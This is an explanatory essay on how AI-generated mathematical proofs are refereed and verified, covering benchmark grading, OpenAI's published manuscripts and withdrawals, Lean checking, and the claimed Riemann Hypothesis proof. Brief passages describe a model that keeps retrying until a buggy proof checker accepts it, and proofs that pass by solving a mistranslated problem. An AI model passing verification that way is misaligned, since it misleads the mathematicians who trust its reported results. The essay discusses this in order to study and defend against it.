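Hiding the systems' names protected against favouritism between companies, but the referees knew that every submission came from an AI system. If this made them more suspicious than of a colleague's paper, the test cannot measure the effect. The referees were also not fully anonymous. One reviewer of Problem 2 complained that a submission cited other papers but not "mine", and the editors admit that readers can deduce who this was. The omitted paper was by Schwartz, who contributed the problem, so Schwartz apparently also judged answers to it.

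The work also differed from ordinary refereeing. The reports compare submissions with the human solution, so at least some referees had a correct proof to guide them. The referees also read several attempts at the same problem, which can make the difficult step easier to spot. Someone refereeing a proof of an open problem has neither advantage. But these referees had much less time. Each had to review about three or four proofs of up to 12 pages in two days, whereas refereeing a proof usually takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

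### A third batch with negative marks

For the third batch, in October 2026, thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade five systems' answers to ten new problems, again without seeing the systems' names. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This distinguishes bad citations from small mathematical errors, both of which the second batch classed as minor revisions.

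Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a submission counted as correct if its referees' average was at least 0.5. Incorrect solutions could score below zero, while a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result scored zero. Jiang and colleagues point out that the evaluation therefore accounts for the burden of reading a wrong proof. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, answering raises a system's expected score only if its proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

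ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. MerLean, an academic harness, solved four. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three, and Humanize, which uses the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege declined to submit proofs for five of the problems. It was right on three of the five it attempted, a better rate than MerLean's four out of ten. That rate may matter more than the total to someone who has to read the proofs.

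Averaging the referees' scores creates its own borderline cases. If two referees give 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the proof passes. If three give 1, 1 and −1, the average is 0.33 and the proof fails, even though two of the three fully accepted it. In *RMA*'s first-batch grading, a split between accepting and rejecting would have left the result inconclusive.

In its press release, First Proof (2026) says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. That implies a score of seven for ProofCouncil in June, but only six of its submissions passed. The seventh is probably Problem 6, for which ProofCouncil submitted nothing. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved the problem if it had submitted a proof, since its base model did. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches because the problems and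 the scoring changed. A difference of one to three problems out of ten could easily come from the choice of problems.

Attribution had improved but was still a weakness. The reviewers found adequate citations in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. With its extra checking, ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

Developers can now test their own systems on the published problems, but their scores may not be comparable. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, a language model compared the system's results with the published answers. The paper states that these grades come from comparing statements, not from reviewing proofs. By that method, ChatGPT's failed answer to Problem 5 in the second batch could have counted as a success.

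### Private problems in IMProofBench

IMProofBench, a separate benchmark by several of the people behind ProofCouncil, also tests models on research-level proofs. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, each problem includes subquestions that a program can grade, but human experts still have to verify the full proof.

IMProofBench keeps its problems private, so its developers can reuse them to test newer models. First Proof publishes its problems, solutions and referee reports, which lets anyone dispute a verdict but means that every batch needs new problems.

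*ProofCouncil* (2026) also tested its system on open problems, one of which came from an author of the paper. To keep the judgement independent, the team gave its proof to three outside experts, who considered the result new and the argument "likely correct". The author and these experts later verified the proof in substance while preparing a follow-up publication.

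## What happened to AI proofs after they were published

Several published AI proofs, like ProofCouncil's proof of an open problem, have been examined a second time. The verdicts took from hours to weeks, and the examiners often answered different questions.

### Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of Erdős's hundreds of problems at erdosproblems.com, objected right away, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom marks a problem "open" when he personally does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s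 ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, notes that Weil's post has since disappeared, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake.

The claim failed because the result was not new, so Bloom did not need to check any proof. None of the measures described so far would have tested for novelty. Bloom corrected the claim quickly because he saw it and it depended on the meaning of a label he had written. The correction would probably have taken longer if the earlier proofs had been in a field that used different terms for the same objects. The Decoder points out that GPT-5 is most useful for finding papers in such cases.

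A counterexample from May 2026, produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, has held up better. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model disproved his conjecture that this number grows only slightly faster than n. *Erdos90*, in the plby repository, now contains a Lean proof of the counterexample, and OpenAI lists five later papers by other researchers as following from the result.

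The same problem shows how a proof can be correct and still miss the intended question. If someone states the problem without saying that the points must be different, a proof can place half of them at one location and the other half one unit away, which gives n²/4 unit-distance pairs. Every step is valid, but the result doesn't interest mathematicians. Short problem statements often leave out such conditions because human readers supply them.

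Mistakes of this kind are common even among people trying to state problems exactly. FormalConjectures, a public collection of problems written in Lean, contained 3,604 statements by 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for statements that did not match their writers' intended meaning, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). One statement may need several fixes, so these figures do not show that 14% of the statements were wrong. A system that "solves" a problem from such a list may still have solved a misstated version, so somebody who knows the problem has to compare the Lean statement with the intended one.

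### The audit of "Ten Advances"

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems in areas such as sphere packing, group theory and cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result. The company takes responsibility for their correctness. The manuscript has 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

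Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, looked at what reviewers had established by 27 August, less than four weeks later. They did not reconstruct the ten proofs. They read 23 documents from a review project that they had organised themselves, 18 of which assess a particular chapter, and sorted the objections into four kinds:

- a confirmed error, such as a false statement or a working counterexample
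- an unresolved gap, where the manuscript does not justify a necessary step well enough for a reader to verify it
- an expository omission, where a reader can recover the missing derivation without changing the claim
- incomplete verification, where the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge either way

They found no confirmed substantive error in any of the principal results. An early review reported an error in Chapter 6 but later withdrew it.

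Chapter 6 concerns two players who cannot communicate and who play many copies of a game at once. The disputed lemma applies when the players are still fairly likely to lose the remaining games:

average over the remaining games of P(lose game i | won the games in D) > δ

A reviewer wrongly concluded that a lemma in the manuscript had its condition backwards, because software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar from a symbol. The manuscript writes "lose" as the symbol for winning with a bar over it, so the reviewer read "win". The objection was correct for the altered formula, which may have a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page, and the revised review is dated 25 August.

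People or models reviewing extracted text can easily reject a correct proof in this way. They could also accept a flawed one, since a lost bar might turn a false statement into a true one. Researchers who give model judges proofs as plain text would not notice either mistake unless somebody compared the text with the original.

Chapter 8 is still unsettled. It determines the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Neither of the two reviewers found an error in the proof. One recommended minor revision, and the other recommended major revision because several analytic passages were too compressed to verify independently. Under First Proof's rules, minor revision would be a pass and major revision a fail, although these reviewers may have used the terms differently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as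 incompletely verified and refuse to average the two recommendations. That seems right, since an average would hide that one specialist could not follow the argument.

The favourable verdicts also vary in depth. One reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated the constant in the main result, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. Chapter 10 calls an optimisation "direct" without showing the steps. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 each had only one assessment. The archive does not always show how much a reviewer relied on AI, and the 18 documents did not come from 18 independent reviewers.

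The project's organisers wrote the audit and disclose that they used AI to help write and check it. The audit found no confirmed error, but this cannot be turned into a probability that the proofs are right, because nobody planted errors in the manuscripts or measured how many errors these reviewers would normally catch. The Lean proofs are stronger evidence that the logic is correct, provided that each formal statement matches the published theorem.

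### Confirmation from later research

Mathematicians also test a result by using it. Someone who builds on a proof has to understand how it works, and may find a fault that a reader would miss. Sienicki and Sienicki trace such work for four of the ten chapters, most of it from the same month as the announcement.

The most direct support is for Chapter 7, on the closest vector problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, and the problem asks for the grid point nearest to a given location. OpenAI's theorem says that even finding a grid point at most n^(1/400) times as far away as the nearest one is hard. A later preprint by Song raises the factor to almost n^(1/8). If no fast method can get within the larger factor, none can get within the smaller one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, as long as the two use the same definitions and assumptions. OpenAI's conclusion would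 then hold even if its own proof had a flaw, provided Song's proof is correct.

The support for Chapter 4 covers only part of its claim. Connes's rigidity conjecture says that certain groups are determined by algebras built from them. OpenAI claimed an infinite family of counterexamples. Zhou, working independently of OpenAI but with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a pair of groups that is enough to refute the conjecture. The refutation therefore no longer depends on OpenAI's work alone, but the audit recorded no one reproducing the infinite family.

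Two papers reuse the method from Chapter 3 for constructing a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Neither includes a line-by-line check of the original proof. In the later work on Chapter 8, Liu determined which bodies reach the maximum volume. That is a separate task from proving that no body exceeds it, and it does not address the doubtful passages.

Later readers also reassessed how original the proofs were. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's initial announcement did not seem to acknowledge. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The reviewers of Chapter 5 similarly judged that its proofs, though very probably correct, apply established methods to a new construction.

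### A sign error in the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a far larger set of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an unreleased model to which OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warns in its repository that some of the others "could have issues" (quoted in Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*).

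The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of the sign error described earlier, which began in one of them and undermined the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The revisions included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and fixing one outdated citation, so not every revised manuscript necessarily contained a wrong proof. Some may have been seriously wrong, though. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a report in The Conversation that OpenAI had corrected manuscripts whose faults invalidated their conclusions.

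Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on Retraction Watch, says OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit. Both could be true if outside readers prompted the audit. The answer matters for judging the company's own checks, because an internal audit that finds a fatal error within a day could have found it before the release.

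Dan Roberts, a head of research at OpenAI, said the company would keep adding formal proofs and corrections, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In November Eigner and colleagues counted 719 manuscripts, the original number less the three withdrawals, and on 29 November Infobae still reported three withdrawals. People may have found further errors, because OpenAI records a correction as a new version and keeps the old one public, so repairing a proof doesn't change the number of manuscripts.

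*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are famous. As of 11 October, the repository's catalogue listed their review status as "unchecked". The catalogue also left out Lean proofs for four of the 38 families. Xie labels 19 families as having a Lean proof of the main result, but did not run any of the proofs through Lean and inspected two of the 19 only in part.

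The survey shows how an error could spread again. One family includes a claimed proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on another OpenAI result, in number theory, which has no Lean proof and itself relies on an unrefereed preprint from August 2026.

Another family, in topology, needs about 1,700 lines of calculation. Several of its intermediate results hold only "up to nonzero scalar", which leaves a constant factor, including its sign, undetermined. The argument later applies a test that depends on signs. Xie does not claim that this proof is wrong, but notes that the manuscript includes no code for its calculations. A reader looking for another error like the one behind the withdrawals might reasonably start with this proof.

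### Why three withdrawals are not an error rate

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%. With the 14 revisions it is 2.4%. Neither figure estimates the share of flawed manuscripts, because both count only the errors that somebody has looked for and found. If readers choose manuscripts at random, the expected number of errors found is

manuscripts × share that are flawed × share that somebody reads closely × share of flaws that a close reader finds

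Nobody knows the last two shares for this release. The table uses invented values to show how much they matter.

| Manuscripts read closely | Fatal flaws a reader finds | Flawed manuscripts implied by three withdrawals | Share of all 722 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 3 | 0.4% |
| Half | 90% | 7 | 0.9% |
| One in ten | 60% | 50 | 7% |
| One in twenty | 50% | 120 | 17% |

The lower rows may better reflect the first weeks. Some manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and told New Scientist that acceptance by mathematicians would take time, as Infobae reports. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Readers can't find errors in a proof they can't follow, so a badly written manuscript can go longer than a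 clear one without a reported error.

Readers go first to famous problems and to their own specialities, so the manuscripts they read are not a random sample. Manuscripts without Lean proofs are also more likely to contain reasoning errors than those with them, and a single error rate for the whole release mixes the two groups. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean, which make up more than half of the release.

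All three withdrawals go back to one wrong sign, so they are not independent events. Someone estimating how often the model makes mistakes needs to count them as one fatal error, while someone deciding whether to rely on a particular manuscript needs to know that three results were lost and what that manuscript depends on.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a more intensive search for errors, which used a tool called OSVerify to check eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. The tool found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. The audit of "Ten Advances" found no surviving error in ten principal results. The two findings are compatible because the OSVerify search counted any nontrivial mistake in a manuscript, while the audit counted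 only mistakes in a main result that reviewers had confirmed.

The eleven preprints also show that one checker's failure to find an error is weak evidence that a proof is correct. In another of OSVerify's cases, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro had fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex went over the new version three more times without objecting, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. These are selected successes for one tool, so they do not show how often it misses errors or raises false alarms.

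To estimate the error rate reliably, we would need a random sample of families, referees who read every sampled proof equally closely, and some planted errors to measure what the referees miss. If the referees would catch any fatal flaw and found none in 60 randomly chosen families, the true rate would probably be below 5%. We cannot use the ten August results this way because OpenAI selected them, and even ten flawless results drawn at random would be compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

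When OpenAI announced "Ten Advances", Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had tried without success. In October it gave the figure as about 4,000, which suggests that roughly one problem in eleven led to a published family, if each family answers one of the problems. This rate measures how often the model produced something OpenAI was willing to publish. It does not measure how many of those publications are correct. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. Researchers can also avoid selecting for successes by testing language models on randomly sampled conjectures, as *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does.

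### How companies should announce results

Sienicki and Sienicki summarize the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, dated 2 June 2026, as stressing transparency, human responsibility, disclosure and independent verifiability. Announcing a result before it has been checked conflicts with independent verifiability, because readers learn of the claim before anyone outside the company that made it can confirm it. The Erdős posts of 2025 are a clear example.

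OpenAI replied in its August announcement that it respected the signers' concerns and agreed that a technology company cannot settle the role of AI in mathematics by itself. It argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. OpenAI did not say in the reply that it would wait for outside checks before announcing a result.

The dispute grew in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Infobae reports that a joint statement with more than 8,000 signatures criticised the company for publishing before there was time to write the work up properly and cite earlier research. On 29 September, an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, urged companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model,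 prompts and computing used, and avoid turning results into marketing exercises, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

A company that publishes a result at once leaves other mathematicians to check it, but if it holds the result back, they may spend months on a problem that a model has already solved. After the three withdrawals, Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested as a compromise that OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have delayed more than half of the main results, including some whose proofs may be correct but hard to formalise.

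OpenAI said it used the panel's advice for the October release and promised better citations and exposition in future releases. It published an average computing cost and the number of problems attempted, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that it left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem. Engadget also says the panel confirmed the results, but the other reports mention only advice on how to release them, which fits better with the repository's "unchecked" label.

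Anyone with enough expertise can check a published proof, but without the prompts, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's statement that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating such statements as unverified until the company releases the model and other people can repeat the results.

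## What a computer-checked proof leaves for people to judge

People still have to determine which theorem each Lean proof among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts proves and what it assumes, though they don't have to search the proofs for sign errors.

### How Lean checks a three-line theorem

This Lean theorem contains the algebra behind the fact that two even numbers have an even sum:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) :
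    2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) :=
  (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

The first two lines name the theorem and state that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b) for all whole numbers a and b from 0 upwards. The statement relies on Lean's definitions of `Nat` (these whole numbers), addition, multiplication and equality. The third line proves it by applying `Nat.mul_add`, a theorem from Lean's library, to 2, a and b, which gives 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b. The ending `.symm` swaps the two sides of that equation.

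The third line is a proof term, an expression that records exactly how the proof uses earlier results. The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks whether each step follows from the rules. It determines what the term proves and compares this with the statement. Without `.symm`, the term would prove the equation with its sides swapped, and Lean would reject it, although most human readers would accept it.

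People usually produce long proof terms by writing commands such as "simplify", which a program called the elaborator turns into a term. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that the elaborator is huge and anyone can extend it, while the kernel, which checks the term, is small. A bug in the elaborator may produce a bad term, but the kernel should reject it.

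### Wrong statements and wrong definitions

Lean ignores what a theorem's name means. If the author had called the theorem above `fermats_last_theorem`, the kernel would still have accepted it.

A more likely mistake is to leave out a condition. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Someone who states it for `Nat`, which includes 0, and forgets the word "positive" has written a false statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model could then submit a valid disproof of that statement, even though the theorem is true. Leaving out the condition that the points differ in the unit-distance problem is the same kind of mistake.

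A statement can also look right but rest on a wrong definition. Suppose someone defines a function called `zeta` that equals 1 everywhere, then proves that all its zeros lie on a certain line. The theorem is trivially true because the function has no zeros. A reader who looks only at the theorem will not notice that the definition is wrong.

Lean's conventions can mislead newcomers. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the library sets 1/0 to 0, and 2 − 3 to 0 for numbers of type `Nat`. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a user who had built an earlier Lean project on the Riemann Hypothesis admits that he had not fully understood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's inputs. He rebuilt the project and reported that the new version compiled without placeholders or extra axioms, which are useful checks, though a project with a wrong definition can pass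 them all.

### Placeholders and extra axioms

Authors can write `sorry` where a proof should go, and Lean will let them use the statement as if they had proved it. This helps with unfinished work and with listing open problems. A file from the American Institute of Mathematics contains the Riemann Hypothesis as a Lean theorem whose entire proof is `sorry`. Lean prints a warning, but in a large project a reader may overlook one placeholder in a lemma that everything else depends on.

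An author can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone who declares the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom can then "prove" it in one word. The command `#print axioms` exposes both tricks by listing everything a theorem ultimately assumes. According to noze, Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, rests on three classical axioms. Roughly, the first makes equivalent statements equal, the second allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one. If the command lists anything else, a person has to decide whether to accept it.

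noze also warns about `native_decide`, a shortcut that hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler. A reader must then trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem consisted of a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

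If the Lean proof differs from the one in the paper, the theorem can be true while the paper contains an error that Lean did not check. A mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma or method from the paper, and to rely on the Lean proof for it, would have to find the same lemma in the code and compare the two versions. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports a separate debate over whether the solution answers the original question, which neither version of the proof can settle.

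### Automatic translation into Lean

Language models now do much of the translation from prose into Lean, which researchers call autoformalization. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta describes how the company Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry. Its roughly 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean. A wrong definition near the beginning of such a work could change the meaning of many later theorems without causing an error message.

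Jiang and colleagues warn that a translated statement can compile, and even have a valid proof, after its meaning has changed. Finding a proof can also be evidence that the translation was wrong. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 hard problems, and translation errors have made 50 of them easy. If the model proves 1% of the correctly translated statements and 80% of the easy ones, it will produce about 10 real solutions and 40 solutions to the wrong problem. The mistranslated statements would then account for about four-fifths of the successes, despite being 5% of the problems.

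Those numbers are invented, and the true rate is hard to estimate. The fixes to FormalConjectures, described earlier, do not measure automatic translation alone. Jiang and colleagues point out that researchers test translation systems on different tasks and with different evaluators, so their results cannot be combined into a single rate. The share of translations that compile is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how many keep their meaning.

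A model can be trained to look for changes in meaning by comparing the two versions. FormalAlign does this and returns a score. Jiang and colleagues think such scores may reduce reviewers' work but do not establish that the versions are equivalent. Reviewers can also check special cases. Trying small numbers, including 0, would expose the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. They can also try to derive a known result from the new definitions, since a wrong definition will often make that result unprovable.

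A reader who knows the subject is still needed, but that reader could check a random sample of the statements instead of all of them.

### A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. A proof would give the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value.

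Alpöge published a four-page note rather than a paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the rest of the release consists of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines of code and no comments. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. A prose version drafted with Claude had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

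The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By contrast, twelve human referees spent four years on an earlier computer-assisted proof, of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, and ended up "99% certain", according to Xataka.

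Kevin Buzzard had published four questions for any proof "checked in Lean" eight days before Alpöge's announcement:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

Alpöge took the statement from Mathlib, which already had a one-line definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described this definition more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. Their project also proved Dirichlet's classical theorem on prime numbers, which is some evidence that the underlying definitions work as intended. Maier reports that people read the definitions and found that they express the classical hypothesis. The definitions exclude the zeros at −2, −4 and so on, and the point s = 1, where the zeta function has no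 finite value but Lean requires one.

Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same 61.6-gigabyte export of the proof, according to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*. Andrew Sutherland rebuilt the code without network access, and his export matched theirs byte for byte. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and malicious code in a project can spoil the verification, according to cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023). The export matters because it holds only data, so checkers can read it without running any of the project's code.

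To answer the third question, volunteers used two tools to compare the theorems in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's statements, and both tools found an exact match. The volunteers also confirmed that the release contained the official Mathlib files, since an altered copy could have redefined the hypothesis. The main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a text search found no `sorry`.

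The fourth question concerns the kernel. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a further check at the University of Waterloo. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files one by one. A separately written kernel, nanoda, accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on. Nanoda took about 28 minutes in Sutherland's tests, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Another kernel, lean4lean, hit a computing limit on five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

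The organisations declared full confidence before all the checks had finished. On the morning of 22 November, Lean's standard kernel and a stricter version were still checking the complete export, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for the official comparison tool, Comparator. By then Lean's kernel had accepted every file separately and four other kernels had accepted the proof, so there was little reason to expect a different result. But the organisations would have lost almost nothing by waiting a few days.

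On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a much shorter rewrite of the proof, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein reports that it passed the complete Comparator run the next day, with six kernels accepting it after five hours. The new version proves the same theorems but is based on the original, so it is not an independent discovery.

The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, but only for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, so the result is narrower than some headlines suggested. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and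 a Lean check alone meets none of these conditions.

Nobody yet has a complete proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in prose that people can read. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions and proves none of them outright, so a reader could accept every step without having a proof. In ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt calls the Lean proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but adds that no human understands it yet.

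### Is one program marking another's work?

Having a computer check a Lean proof written by a model isn't circular, though Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that it can look that way. Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, applies fixed rules to every step, and confident writing has no effect on it. It can go wrong only through a fault in its code, its rules or the computer that runs it, whereas a language model acting as judge may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof.

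Such faults do occur. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving the number when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof supposedly showed that some number never reaches 1, but it didn't identify one.

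While looking into objections, Kumar found that the same method could make Lean accept a false statement, from which anyone can prove anything. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that the kernel had skipped a check on certain complicated data types. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced the problem to a small example and sent it on 28 July to Lean's developers, who released a fix the same day.

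Proof checkers can have bugs, which qualifies the earlier assumption that their false acceptance rate is zero. A model that keeps trying until the kernel accepts may find a bug before it finds a valid proof, especially if the theorem is false. The risk is greatest for long, unreadable proofs of surprising results.

The main defence is to use several kernels. Lean (2026) lists versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and invites anyone to submit another, because a disagreement between two kernels can reveal a bug in one of them. Separately written kernels are unlikely to contain the same coding error, but they can share a mistake if their programmers worked from the same faulty description of the rules. Six kernels therefore do not necessarily provide six independent checks. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which introduced the kernel written in Lean, acknowledges reasons not to write a truly independent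 checker in Lean, but notes that people can use Lean to prove that a kernel written in Lean works correctly.

Two of the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. That guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is sound, which nearly all mathematicians accept. It addresses the possibility that the kernels share a flaw in Lean's logic, which adding more kernels would not do.

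Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That fairly describes the risk of an error in the steps, but the formal statement could also be wrong, which people can check by reading it.

People also have to trust whoever ran the checks. Rubinstein used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, to check a proof that Claude had helped write. But the verdicts came from the kernels, and he published his scripts and a dated log of the problems he ran into, so others can repeat the check without Claude.

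## Judging whether a correct proof is useful

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is almost certainly correct, but nobody can yet learn from reading it why the hypothesis is true. Whether a correct proof is useful depends on who reads it, what they want from it, and sometimes what other people later do with it.

### Five ways a proof can be useful

Here are two proofs that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. The first uses induction. The formula holds for n = 1, and adding n + 1 to n(n + 1)/2 gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula for the next number. In the second, we write the sum forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1).

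Both proofs are correct, clear and quick to check. The induction proof works only if you already know the formula, whereas the second proof finds it and shows where it comes from. The second method is also easier to reuse, because it works for 3 + 7 + 11 + … and any other sum whose terms are equally spaced.

| Quality | What a judge can do when the proof appears | What may emerge only later |
|---|---|---|
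| Clear to its readers | Ask people from the intended audience to follow it | Whether other audiences can |
| Short enough to check | Time a careful reading | Little |
| Explanatory | Ask a reader for the main idea | Whether the idea explains related results |
| New in method | Search the literature and ask specialists | An earlier source that everyone missed |
| Reusable | Ask who needs the result or the method | Whether anyone builds on it |

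The value of an idea can take a long time to become clear. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, gives the example of Copernicus, whose model with circular orbits was less accurate than Ptolemy's older one. Confirming such ideas can take decades or longer. A proof can be checked sooner, but the value of its method may still be unclear for years.

### Measuring the quality of competition proofs

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* introduced ProofRank, a benchmark that compares correct proofs of 382 high-school competition problems. Every problem has a known final answer, which makes correctness easier to check. ProofRank measures five qualities:

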